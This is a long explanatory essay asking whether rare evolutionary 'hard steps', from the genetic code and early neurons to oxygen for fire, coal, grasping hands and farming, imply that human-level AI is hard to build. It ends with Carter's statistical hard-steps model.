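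Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that the path through both games passes through a saddle point. A ball rolling down from the front of a horse's saddle heads for the middle, but a slight push to one side makes it fall off. In the same way, evolution might approach a shared code and then lose it through small errors or a few more freeloaders. They see a similar bottleneck in symbolic language, where speakers and listeners must agree on signals while members of a group learn to trust one another in risky joint work, such as hunting large animals. Honeybees dance to show where food is, but they can't put one message inside another, negate a message or build up a lasting store of knowledge. Prokopenko and colleagues therefore think bees have not crossed the language threshold.

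The genetic code appeared early, which would be surprising if it was so hard to evolve. Prokopenko and colleagues reply that it may have had to appear early or not at all, because life based on RNA might have become so dependent on its ribozymes that it could no longer switch to coded proteins. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since an early code would fit both an easy origin and a very hard one. The researchers acknowledge that they have not simulated the transitions in detail and are generalising from one history of life. They suggest why the code might be improbable but don't estimate how improbable it was.

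Even if they are right that the code was a trillion-to-one step, AI engineers already have digital codes and processors that execute them, so they don't have to wait for the two to arise together. They also don't need the loop, because factories make the processors and a program can run without containing instructions for building its own chip. When a similar loop does occur in computing, people can break it from outside. For example, some compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions, are written in the language they translate. Programmers write the first version in a different language.

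Prokopenko and colleagues worry that AI could disrupt the shared language and institutions on which societies depend. They also mention experiments with evolved neural networks in which tight limits on attention and memory led to compressed, robust internal representations, so a bottleneck may sometimes help a search. Neither point is a reason to think that engineers must rediscover the genetic code to build AI.

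### Baum and the organisation of the genome

The computer scientist Eric Baum gave a better reason to take the early steps seriously in his 2004 book *What Is Thought?*. He argued that some of the evolution relevant to AI happened before nervous systems appeared, because the genome had already become organised in a way that made it a valuable representation for an evolutionary search. He was replying to the argument that all of it happened in nervous systems, during the past billion years. If he is right, an engineer who starts with random computer programs lacks something that the first animals with neurons inherited.

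Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, far too few for evolution to have found genomes by trying them at random. Even 10^40 trials would not cover every DNA sequence of 67 letters, and the human genome has about 3 billion. Shulman and Bostrom object that Baum counted only one planet, while observers could exist because the search got lucky on one of very many. Such luck could explain a few extremely improbable discoveries, but not whole genomes, since trials on even 10^1000 planets like Earth would cover only sequences of up to about 1,700 letters. Evolution must therefore have had a great deal of structure to exploit.

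In a review of the book, Palermo (2020) explains that the genome is a compact program compared with the vast amount of computation that produced it, and that Baum thought this compactness allowed minds to generalise. The physicist Steve Hsu applied this idea to AI in a blog post, *Eric Baum* (2009). He argued that developers would somehow have to replicate this compression, and that a crude estimate of the computation nature used made their success look unlikely.

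The way a genome is organised can change how hard a problem is. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) gives the example of an animal that would benefit from being taller. If separate genes control its front and back legs, it needs at least two mutations, and an animal with only one may be lopsided and worse off. If the same genes control all four legs, a single mutation can make them all longer. Under the assumptions of the fitness valley example above, the single mutation would take hold after about 1,000 generations, compared with about a billion for two separate ones.

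This kind of organisation need not have been a hard step, because selection can build it up gradually. Baum's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about how much work evolution did than as a claim about luck. It challenges estimates of the work needed to evolve AI from scratch that count only animals with nervous systems. Bacteria and other simple cells outnumber insects by more than 10^11 to one, so such estimates could leave out nearly all of the trials that prepared the genome.

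This is less worrying for people who train neural networks, because the networks have their own representations that make improvement easier. A small change to one connection usually changes a network's behaviour only slightly, so training can proceed by small steps. Many networks that recognise images also apply the same set of numbers to every part of a picture, so one adjustment can improve the detection of edges everywhere, much as one mutation can lengthen all four legs. People designed these arrangements within decades, and much of the genome's organisation would not have helped them, since it is for building bodies out of proteins.

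Baum also thought evolution had compressed a great deal of knowledge about the world into the structure of our brains. A newborn with that knowledge could learn much faster than a network that starts from random numbers. But that knowledge entered the genes that shape brains after neurons existed, so this part of his argument gives no reason to think AI depends on a lucky origin of life or of complex cells.

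## Could the rare step be something a civilisation needs but a mind does not?

The dates of the hard steps are available only to observers who know roughly how old the Earth is and how long the Sun will last, which requires a society that does science. An animal can be intelligent without smelting metal or dating rocks. If scientific societies are very rare, the reason could be something they need besides intelligence, such as air in which fires burn or coal near the surface. AI researchers already have these things, so their rarity would not make AI harder to build.

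Carter's wording leaves this possibility open. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, he sometimes described the outcome as intelligent observers and sometimes as a "scientific civilization". Some later authors defined intelligence as the ability to build radio telescopes.

Even within our own species, technology has changed without matching changes in intelligence. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, but modern science has existed for only a few centuries. Shulman gave Patel the example of Tasmania, whose small, isolated population lost some of the fishing techniques its ancestors had used. A small group invents less, and it can lose a skill when the few people who know it die, even if its members are as intelligent as before.

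A hard step in Carter's sense has a long expected wait, but civilisations could also be rare because they need conditions that depend on how a planet formed. A planet that starts without these conditions cannot acquire them later. Such "try-once" steps can make observers just as rare as hard steps can, but they don't explain why observers would arrive late in a planet's habitable window.

### Air that supports fire

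Copper melts at 1,083 °C and iron at 1,535 °C, and early metalworkers reached such temperatures by burning wood or charcoal. Balbi and Frank (2023), in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, argue that open fires need air with at least 18% oxygen, more than large animals need. The table shows their figures and a minimum for people that *A reassessment* bases on the highest permanent settlements.

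| Oxygen in the air | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2% | Complex cells and very small many-celled organisms |
| 2% | Animals about 1 mm across with a simple circulation |
| 11 to 12% | Long-term human life, and animals the size of the smallest mammals |
| 16% | Paper can burn, but is hard to light |
| 18% | Fires can start and keep going in the open |
| 20% | Fires light reliably |
| 21% | The present atmosphere |

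On a planet whose air is 14% oxygen, people could live and think but could not light a fire. They might get some heat from hot springs or by focusing sunlight, but Balbi and Frank note that wood is easier to use, carry and find. Fluorine and chlorine can also burn fuel, but they are too reactive to build up in an atmosphere.

Earth's oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, after roughly 91% of the planet's history. Around 200 and 180 million years ago, it may have dropped too low for fire for a few tens of millions of years, but it recovered, so returning to a level that supports fire was probably not hard. Reaching that level the first time may not have been hard either. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* cites models in which the rise to modern levels was only a matter of time once photosynthesis was releasing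 oxygen. On a planet with different rocks or volcanoes, though, the rise might come too late or never happen.

Fire may also have helped to make us intelligent. People may have controlled it as early as 1.5 million years ago. Cooked food provides more energy than raw food, which arguably allowed larger brains and smaller teeth. In that case, a shortage of oxygen could have held back the evolution of intelligence as well as metalworking. But fire's contribution was energy, which AI developers can get from the electricity grid.

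### Continents and life on land

The Drake equation multiplies a series of factors to estimate how many civilisations in our galaxy could send radio signals. One factor is the fraction of planets with life that also produce intelligent life, which Frank Drake originally assumed was 100%. According to Eos' *A Step Closer to Solving the Fermi Paradox*, the geoscientists Robert Stern and Taras Gerya think the true fraction is at least 500 times smaller, because intelligent life needs oceans, continents and long-lasting plate tectonics.

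Plate tectonics is the movement of the slabs that form Earth's surface. It pushes up mountains, and erosion washes phosphorus and other nutrients from them into the sea. It also splits and joins habitats, which helps new species form. Continents and oceans can exist together only if a planet has the right amount of water. Stern and Gerya estimate that with less than about 0.3 times the water in Earth's oceans, the plates would not keep sinking and moving, and with more than about 1.2 times, the sea would cover nearly all the land. They think only 0.02% to 1% of planets are in this range, and fewer than 17% have lasting plate tectonics. Multiplying these fractions gives at most one planet in 600, and perhaps fewer than one in 30,000.

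These figures are very uncertain. In another model, some land remains even with two or three times Earth's water. Stern and Gerya also believe that modern plate tectonics began within the last billion years, shortly before animals became large and diverse, while many geologists think it began more than 2.5 billion years ago. Gerya (2025), in *Human civilization must survive on geological times*, suggests that ours may be the only technological civilisation in the Milky Way. But one planet in 30,000 is still a mild filter compared with one in a trillion, and the amount of water is a try-once condition.

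Moving onto land was a separate step. One of the eight publications that Mills and colleagues compared counts land ecosystems as a hard step. Land plants seem to have evolved only once, but vertebrates, insects and snails moved onto land separately, so the move was probably not very hard for animals once there were plants to eat.

Land animals needed new limbs and senses, and this may have favoured better brains. But octopuses are quite intelligent, and their ancestors never left the sea. An ocean planet might therefore have clever animals that could never build a furnace.

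### The asteroid impact and grasping hands

About 66 million years ago, an asteroid roughly 10 km wide struck what is now Mexico and wiped out all the dinosaurs except birds. Most mammals had been small until then, but afterwards many lineages grew larger and spread into new habitats. People might not exist if the asteroid had missed Earth.

The impact was probably not a hard step, however. Asteroids of this size probably hit the Earth every 100 million to a few hundred million years, so a habitable window of 5 to 6 billion years should include many such impacts. The timing may have mattered, since an impact before mammals existed could not have helped them. But intelligent animals might have evolved without an impact, since crows, which are descended from dinosaurs, use tools. The impact helped human intelligence evolve by removing mammals' competitors, an obstacle that AI researchers do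 not face.

Hands are more closely connected with thought. Shulman pointed out to Patel that whales have large brains but no hands, which limits what they can gain from being clever. A primate can use its intelligence in more ways because it can grip sticks and stones.

In *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) compared 95 living and fossil primate species. Those with relatively long thumbs, which help with a precise grip, tended to have larger brains. Relative thumb length was linked to the size of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, but not to that of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Humans and most of their extinct relatives have unusually long thumbs but fit the same trend as other primates. The correlation doesn't show whether better hands led to larger brains or the reverse.

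Hands like ours may not have been hard to evolve. *The evolution of human and ape hand proportions* concludes that the length of our thumbs relative to our fingers has changed little since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Capuchin monkeys and geladas, a kind of African monkey, independently evolved relatively long thumbs. If hands made the benefits of larger brains outweigh their drawbacks, they removed an obstacle AI developers don't face, because developers can reward a model for solving problems even if it can't hold a tool.

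### Farming and a stable climate

Science also depends on farming, because hunter-gatherers can seldom support many full-time specialists. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) argues that nobody could have farmed during the last ice age. The air had about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 250 when the present warm period began 11,600 years ago, so plants grew less well. The climate was also far less stable. Sediments off California show that the water temperature swung by about 8 °C during the ice age and has swung by about 2 °C since. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade.

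Events in the Near East fit this explanation. During a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago, people there settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. They returned to a more mobile life when the cold came back, and farming began only after the climate became stable again.

People then took up farming independently in several parts of the world, with different crops, such as millet in northern China. This is strong evidence that farming was an easy step once the climate allowed it. The wait for a suitable climate was probably also short by geological standards. Ice ages have come and gone roughly every 100,000 years for the past million years. Even if only one warm period in ten were stable enough for farming, the average wait would be about a million years, or a thousandth of the time Earth has left. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* instead explains the timing of farming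 by the seasons, but this is also a climatic cause.

Farming started long after *Homo sapiens* appeared, so it can't explain how our brains evolved. But Richerson and colleagues think that people in the previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago, were probably not yet mentally or culturally capable of developing agriculture. If they are right, a stable climate would not have been enough for farming without some earlier change in how people thought or learned from one another.

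### Accessible fuel

Coal is perhaps the clearest example of something a civilisation might need but a mind does not. Taiz, Ward and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Drake equation and fossil fuels* that the Industrial Revolution could not have happened without coal. A city before the industrial age used 20 to 30 watts per square metre, and a forest produces at most about 0.5 watts of fuel over the same area, so the city needed a forest about 50 times its own size. Coalfields and oilfields supply 1,000 to 10,000 watts per square metre. Most oil was too deep to reach without steel drills, but early coal mines were often less than 30 metres deep.

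Earth's great coal deposits came largely from swamp forests on the supercontinent Pangaea. Taiz and colleagues think the deposits formed through a series of geological and climatic accidents that would be hard to repeat, so another planet could have intelligent inhabitants but little coal.

Britain was not as close to the limit of its wood supply in 1720 as one of their examples suggests. They report that British ironmaking used 830,000 tons of wood that year, which they say required nearly 180,000 square kilometres of forest. But at 0.5 watts per square metre, a square kilometre of forest produces roughly 900 tons of dry wood a year, so less than 1,000 square kilometres would have been enough. Even with a tenth of that yield, the ironmakers would have needed less than 10,000. Wood could still have run short as industry grew.

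Lewis Dartnell, who has written a book on how to rebuild civilisation, agrees that industry has to burn fuel. In Live Science's *Intelligent aliens would need a power supply to jump-start their civilization*, he says that wind power alone would not provide the heat needed to smelt and cast metal. But in an essay excerpted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, he argues that the fuel does not have to be a fossil fuel.

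A society without coal might therefore industrialise slowly, with fewer people and smaller cities. Taiz and colleagues doubt that charcoal, wind and water could have powered urban industry even over centuries, but a delay of 100,000 years would use up only one ten-thousandth of the billion years that Earth has left. Coal would be a true bottleneck only if industry were almost impossible without it.

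*On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) roughly guesses that one civilisation in a thousand becomes technological, based on how many human civilisations have thrived. Even if this is right, a planet may produce many civilisations, and with 1,000 independent ones, the chance that at least one becomes technological would be about 63%. Real civilisations also learn from one another and inherit knowledge from earlier ones, which should improve the odds.

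### Rare civilisations and common minds

If one of these conditions was the bottleneck, the galaxy could have many species that reason as well as we do but never build a radio telescope, so astronomers would hear nothing from them. Civilisations would then be rare because of a lack of fire or fuel rather than a lack of workable designs for a mind, so we could not infer from their rarity how hard it is to build AI.

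Suppose we learned that civilisations are extremely rare, and that the only possible causes were a hard step in cognition and a missing condition such as fire or coal. If we had never considered the missing condition, we would have to conclude that there was a cognitive hard step. But if we had given each cause an independent 20% chance beforehand, the probability of a cognitive hard step would now be about 56%. If we then found that the missing condition really was a bottleneck, that probability would fall back to 20%, but not to zero, because both causes could be present.

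Earth's history also gives some reason to doubt that human-level minds are common. Whales, octopuses and crows have lived on the same planet as us, with the same oxygen and continents, and none of them has come close to human reasoning. A lack of coal cannot explain that. Perhaps the benefits of larger brains did not outweigh the drawbacks for those animals, or perhaps human reasoning required a rare evolutionary change in how brains work.

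## Did early nervous systems and learning hold a hard step that engineers must repeat?

Crows, octopuses and people evolved intelligence separately, but they all inherited their neurons from the same wormlike ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom worry that this ancestor's nervous system may have evolved through extraordinary luck. If the odds against it were a trillion to one, every intelligent animal on Earth would still have inherited the result, so the fact that intelligence later evolved several times does not help us judge how unlikely that nervous system was.

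The lucky feature may have been inconspicuous. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with eyes, which evolved many times and look very different in people, octopuses and fruit flies. These eyes all detect light with proteins called opsins and depend on some of the same control genes, such as PAX6, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Similarly, some obscure feature of early neurons might have done little for the worm but allowed its descendants to evolve large, capable brains. Shulman suggests in his slides that our neurons may be "observer-selected to be extensible", since planets where neurons could not be scaled up would have no one to study them.

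The dates of evolutionary steps might not show whether Earth was lucky in the kind of nervous system it got. Suppose nervous systems appear quickly on most planets with animals, but very few are of a kind that can evolve into a human-level brain, and whichever kind appears first fills the available niches and keeps out better ones. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such dead ends would make intelligent life rarer without changing the typical dates of the steps on planets where it does evolve.

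If early nervous systems and learning depended on a lucky accident, that would matter more to AI than a lucky first cell, because engineers also need a way to compute and learn. If they found one, though, progress might then be fast. Shulman notes that human-level AI may follow mouse-level AI with little warning. That would make sense if the first nervous systems required a lot of luck to evolve, but getting from mice to people required little more.

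### Signals before neurons

A typical neuron sends electrical pulses along a thin fibre and releases chemicals onto the next cell at a junction called a synapse. Much of this chemical machinery is older than neurons. *Choanoflagellates and the ancestry of neurosecretory vesicles* compares 28 proteins from the small sacs in which neurons store their chemical signals. Most of these proteins also occur in single-celled organisms, including choanoflagellates, the closest living relatives of animals. Yañez-Guerra, Thiel and Jékely (2022), in *Premetazoan Origin of Neuropeptide Signaling*, report that a choanoflagellate also makes the precursor of phoenixin, a small protein that animals use to send signals between cells.

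Placozoans, flat sea animals about a millimetre across, give some idea of what came next. They have no neurons, but they glide, feed and contract in a coordinated way. In *Stepwise emergence of the neuronal gene expression program in early animal evolution* (2023), Najle, Grau-Bové and colleagues measured gene activity in more than 65,000 cells from four kinds of placozoan. They found 14 cell types that release signalling peptides and use many of the same genes as neurons, including genes for the sending side of a synapse. These cells have no fibres or synapses, so their signals spread to nearby cells. Their development from precursor cells also resembles that of neurons.

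Neurons seem to have evolved through steps that were each useful, rather than by crossing a fitness valley. Chemical signals already helped coordinate a small body, and a cell that grew a fibre could then have sent them faster and to a particular target. The last step may still have been unlikely. Placozoans separated from other animals 750 to 800 million years ago, and unless they once had neurons and lost them, they have had most of the parts of a neuron ever since without evolving one. This may be because such a small, flat animal has little use for neurons.

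### Did neurons evolve twice?

If neurons evolved twice, they were probably not a hard step. The best candidates for a second origin are comb jellies, which are transparent swimming predators. *The Ctenophore Genome and the Evolutionary Origins of Neural Systems* (Moroz, Kocot and colleagues, 2014) reports the genome of one species and the active genes of ten others. Many genes that turn cells into neurons in other animals were missing. Tests also suggested that comb jellies do not use serotonin, dopamine, acetylcholine or several other common chemicals to send signals between cells. If all neurons had a single origin, comb jellies must have lost much of the original machinery and replaced it while remaining active hunters. Moroz and colleagues thought a separate origin was the simpler explanation.

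Jékely, Paps and Nielsen (2015) disagreed in *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems*, pointing to features that comb jellies share with other animals, including signalling peptides, direct channels between cells, and molecules on the sending side of synapses. These features are consistent with a single origin of nervous systems, though the peptides are weaker evidence now that biologists have found them in organisms without neurons.

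The dispute is partly about the animal family tree. Sponges have no neurons, so if comb jellies branched off before sponges did, either neurons evolved twice or sponges lost them. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* describes nearly 20 years of studies that have put first one group and then the other at the base of the tree. The order is hard to determine because the two groups may have branched off within five million years of each other, which left little time for telltale genetic changes to build up. In 2023, Darrin Schultz and colleagues looked instead at how genes are arranged on chromosomes. Comb jellies and single-celled relatives of animals share some arrangements that sponges, jellyfish and other animals lack, which suggests that comb jellies branched off first. *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies* questions how strong the statistical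 evidence is.

A study in *Science* cautiously favored sponges as the first group to branch off from all other animals in November 2025, but its authors asked the journal to withdraw it after other researchers found errors in the analysis. The journal announced the retraction in February 2026 (Thorp, *Retraction of Research Article*). Casey Dunn, one of the critics, says the corrected data strongly support comb jellies instead. Even if biologists knew which group branched off first, they might not know whether neurons evolved once or twice, because either tree is compatible with both possibilities (*Independent origins of neurons and synapses*).

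Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, reconstructed five neurons from the nerve net of a young comb jelly and found that they had fused into one network, with no synapses between them. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* argues that this fusion is probably a later specialisation, since some neurons in other animals fuse too. Comb jellies do have synapses elsewhere. Jokura, Jasek and colleagues (2026), in *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst*, mapped the organ that senses gravity and found three fused neurons of another kind, which together made about 350 synapses.

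If neurons are as likely to have evolved twice as once, the chance that they were a trillion-to-one step is at most about 50%. But even if they did evolve twice, evolving a kind that could support a large brain might still have been a hard step. Comb jellies have never evolved anything like an octopus's brain, and every clever animal we know of comes from the other line. Perhaps comb jellies had no use for a large brain, or perhaps their kind of nervous system could not grow into one.

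### The origins of learning

Perhaps the lucky step was learning. In associative learning, an animal connects a cue with what follows it, or an action with its result. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka distinguish simple forms from "unlimited associative learning". According to *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, an animal with the unlimited form can learn a practically limitless number of associations among stimuli and a similar range of rewarded actions. Ginsburg and Jablonka treat this ability as a marker of consciousness, but it is also a useful measure of how flexibly an animal learns.

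*Consciousness* reports that researchers have found unlimited associative learning in every vertebrate tested, in some arthropods, and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Fossils suggest that the brain structures that support it appeared in vertebrates and arthropods during the Cambrian, about 540 to 485 million years ago, and in the octopus group around 250 million years later. It therefore seems to have evolved two or three times, so it was probably not a hard step for animals that could already learn in simpler ways. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* describes Ginsburg and Jablonka's hypothesis that learning helped drive the rapid spread of new animal forms in the Cambrian. If so, better learning brought large benefits straight away, and natural selection would have readily favoured it.

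Simple associative learning may be almost as old as neurons. In 2021, *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* could cite only one report of it in jellyfish and their relatives, a result in a sea anemone that later work had not replicated. In 2023, Jan Bielecki and colleagues tested Caribbean box jellyfish, which have no central brain. Each jellyfish has four structures, each with six eyes and about 1,000 neurons, that it uses to steer around tree roots in murky water.

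Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain* describes how the researchers put the jellyfish in tanks with different walls. Bold black and white stripes looked like nearby roots, and the jellyfish avoided them from the start. In plain grey tanks, they kept hitting the walls. Faint grey and white stripes looked like distant roots, so the jellyfish bumped into the walls at first, but they learned to keep clear after three to five collisions. Outside scientists found this plausible but wanted to know how long the memory lasts and whether it fades once the stripes no longer predict a collision.

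Jellyfish and people may have inherited associative learning from a common ancestor, which would make it very old. If their lineages evolved it separately, it was not very hard to evolve. It could even be older than neurons, since *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* cites reports of associative learning in bacteria, fungi and plants. So there is little sign that learning itself was a hard step once animals had neurons. It remains unclear whether our ancestors' method of learning was unusually good at training billions of neurons together. We can't find that out from an animal with a few thousand neurons, but engineers' attempts to train very large networks can help.

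### What engineers have found so far

The basic unit of an artificial neural network came from biology. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires when enough of its inputs are active. In later versions, each input has a weight. If two inputs each have a weight of 1 and the unit fires when the total is above 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are on. Modern units still add up weighted inputs, but they usually give a graded output instead of either firing or staying silent.

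A real neuron does much more than a single unit in an artificial network. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex. Copying a brain would therefore take more computation, but the result does not show that a neuron can do something a group of simple units cannot, since a group of simple units imitated the modeled neuron.

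Engineers also use a method of learning that resembles one in the brain. A program predicts how much reward it will get, compares this with what happens, and corrects its prediction by part of the difference. Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and the program starts by predicting 0. If it corrects a tenth of its error each time, it will predict about 0.65 after ten trials and more than 0.99 after 50. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a version for longer chains of events, drawing partly on psychologists' theories of how animals learn.

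Neuroscientists then found a close match in the brain. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague described how monkeys' dopamine-releasing neurons fired when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a light predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead, and if the juice did not come, their activity dipped at the moment it was due. This is how a signal for errors in predicted reward should behave. Engineers devised a solution similar to one that had evolved, which suggests that such solutions are not especially rare, although the engineers had a hint from animal behaviour.

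Backpropagation, the calculation that makes gradient descent practical, owes much less to biology. Training software could change one weight at a time and measure whether the errors shrink, but with a million weights it would have to run the network about a million times for every adjustment. Backpropagation works backwards from the errors at the output and reuses intermediate results, so it calculates the effect of all million weights with roughly the computation of three runs. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying mathematics in 1970, and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, made its use in neural networks widely known.

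The brain probably does not use backpropagation in this form. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), Francis Crick objected that it would need detailed error signals to travel backwards through the network, and neurons mostly send signals one way. The backward signals would also have to use the same weights as the forward ones. Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that small networks can still learn if the backward weights are random and fixed, so a cruder method might be enough for the brain. But Bartunov and colleagues reported in 2018 that this method and similar ones did much worse than backpropagation on a large image-recognition task. Neuroscientists still do not know what determines which of the brain's trillions of connections change.

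If early neurons were lucky to have a way of learning that still works in very large networks, engineers seem to have found a substitute, because backpropagation can train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. An observation selection effect can't explain their success, since people would still exist if nobody had found a way to train large networks. Researchers went from the first model neurons to effective training of many-layered networks in a little over 40 years, which would be surprising if only one in a trillion ways of learning worked well.

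### What might still be missing

Some neuroscientists think that AI lacks much of what evolution put into brains before any learning begins. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), Anthony Zador points out that young animals can do a lot with little practice. Foals walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. He argues that most animals get most of their abilities from their genes, and that people overestimate how much clever learning contributes.

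The genes can't contain a full wiring diagram, however. The 3 billion letters of the human genome can hold at most 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and it takes about 37 bits to specify which of 100 billion neurons a connection leads to. A complete diagram would need about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Evolution had to produce compact rules for growing a brain, and he suspects, as Baum did, that this compactness helps with generalising.

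Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev and colleagues compressed trained networks by several orders of magnitude, then generated new networks from the compressed description. Without any training, the new networks sometimes performed nearly as well as the originals. On harder problems, they also adapted better to new tasks.

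The small size of the genome limits how much innate structure engineers could be missing, but not how hard that structure would be to find, since even a little information is hard to find if partly correct guesses work no better than wrong ones. But brains probably acquired most of their innate structure in small, useful steps, because a slightly better instinct for walking or hunting helps an animal straight away. AI developers also don't have to fit what a network has learned into a genome. They can copy all its weights into the next machine, whereas a child inherits none of the connections its parents formed by learning.

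Innate drives are another candidate for a hard step. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One part, which he thinks makes up about 96% of the human brain's volume, starts with almost no knowledge and learns during life. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains innate drives and reactions that steer the learning. For example, nobody has to teach a baby that pain is bad, and the baby can use pain to learn which objects to avoid.

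The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone made a related case to Patel in December 2025. He argued that AI researchers have worked hard on network design but have given too little attention to the goals they train networks to meet. A language model's basic training uses one simple goal, predicting text. Evolution may have given the brain many goals, which switch on at different ages and in different regions, and these may help people learn a lot from little experience.

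This could explain much about how people learn, but it need not mean that AI requires the same goals. Byrnes himself separates the drives that general intelligence may need, such as curiosity, from others that people happen to have, such as a wish for friends. A developer can leave out hunger and jealousy. The drives to explore and to understand may be harder to do without, though developers can at least write and test different versions of them, and a drive that is only partly right can still improve learning. (Byrnes worries more that developers will build capable AI without the social instincts that make most people kind.)

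### Physical skill

The gap between AI and animals has been especially clear in movement. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to move and behave as well as a real one. They argued that animals spent hundreds of millions of years refining their ability to deal with the physical world, and that abilities such as language and reasoning were built on top of it recently. On this view, researchers may never reproduce human skills soundly if they skip the skills that simpler animals such as mice already have.

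Robots have since improved through much the same methods as other AI systems. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model trained on about 400 hours of housework by mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with a much larger mixture of images, text and data from other robots. The model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes new to it, though it still made mistakes. In the same year, Vaxenburg and colleagues published *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*. They built a detailed virtual fly and used artificial neural networks and rewards to teach it to walk and fly along paths that real flies had taken.

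Both results count against the idea that physical skill depends on some unknown property of biological neurons, because ordinary artificial units and backpropagation produced a good deal of it. Neither result amounts to a robot as agile as a squirrel, but much of the remaining difficulty may come from the body and the training data. A squirrel has thousands of touch sensors and light, quick muscles, and a robot can't learn from billions of examples on the internet, as a language model can.

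Human-level AI may not need such agility. People who are paralysed from birth can become excellent mathematicians, which shows that a mind can reach a human level without practising physical skills. Their brains did evolve to control moving bodies, though, so intelligence may still depend on that history.

### Different from the brain, or worse without it?

Simulations of real insect brains test more directly what neurons contribute. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly, using a map of about 50 million connections. They treated each neuron as a simple unit that builds up charge, leaks some of it and fires at a threshold. Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model also predicted which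 other neurons took part, and most of the predictions they tested in living flies were right.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with the same wiring as the part of a fly's brain that detects motion. They then used backpropagation to set the properties of neurons and connections that the wiring map does not show. The network's units came to respond much as the real neurons do, in agreement with 26 earlier studies. Backpropagation produced settings close to those that evolved, even though a fly almost certainly does not learn to see that way.

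These simulations make it less likely that neurons rely on some subtle mechanism that simple models leave out, at least for tasks like seeing movement and tasting. They are weaker evidence about learning, because the researchers copied the wiring from a fly, and the feeding model could not learn anything new. Large brains could still have a special method of learning that researchers have not noticed.

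To show that such a method was a hard step for AI as well as for evolution, one would have to find something that AI systems cannot learn without it, however large they become. A difference between brains and machines is not enough. For example, people need far less text than language models do, perhaps partly because the brain has a better learning method. If developers can compensate with more data and computing power, building AI without that method is more expensive but does not depend on a trillion-to-one discovery.

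## What do the dates of the great transitions say about where the hard steps fall?

Engineers can find out whether AI needs something that early brains had, but not whether evolution needed luck to produce it. The dates of the main steps in the history of life give some evidence on the second question. Observers appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, with roughly a billion years left in its habitable window. A simple statistical model uses this lateness to estimate how many hard steps there were, but it is much less useful for identifying which steps were hard.

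### Carter's coincidence

In 1983, Carter noticed that the Earth's age, nearly 5 billion years, is similar to the Sun's hydrogen-burning lifetime of about 10 billion years. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, he assumed that evolution and the life of a star "have nothing directly to do with each other". For all anyone knew, evolution might typically take 10 million years to produce intelligent observers, or 10^20 years, so it would be odd if it happened to take about as long as a star lasts.

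Carter compared three possibilities for how long evolution typically takes to produce observers. If it needs much less time than the Sun provides, observers should have appeared while the Earth was young. If it needs about the same time, the match is a coincidence. If it needs far more time, most planets never have observers, and the few exceptions tend to get them late, because the chance of having finished several unlikely steps rises steeply with time. Carter preferred the third possibility because it makes our late arrival unsurprising. He rejected the first partly because he could not think of anything that would have delayed evolution for billions of years, but geologists have since suggested several possible causes.

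### Why the gaps hide the difficulty

Suppose n hard steps must happen in a fixed order, and each has a constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is done. If a step's rate is λ, the probability density of waiting a time t for it is λe^(−λt). For a hard step, λ is so small that e^(−λt) stays close to 1 throughout a window of length T, so the step is about as likely to happen in one year of the window as in any other.

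We multiply the densities for the steps to get the density for the whole chain, which is approximately λ1 × λ2 × … × λn for every set of waits that fits into the window. The chance that a planet finishes the chain in time is about λ1 × λ2 × … × λn × T^n/n!, where T is the length of the window. Making one step a thousand times harder therefore makes success a thousand times rarer, but it doesn't make any set of dates more likely than another.

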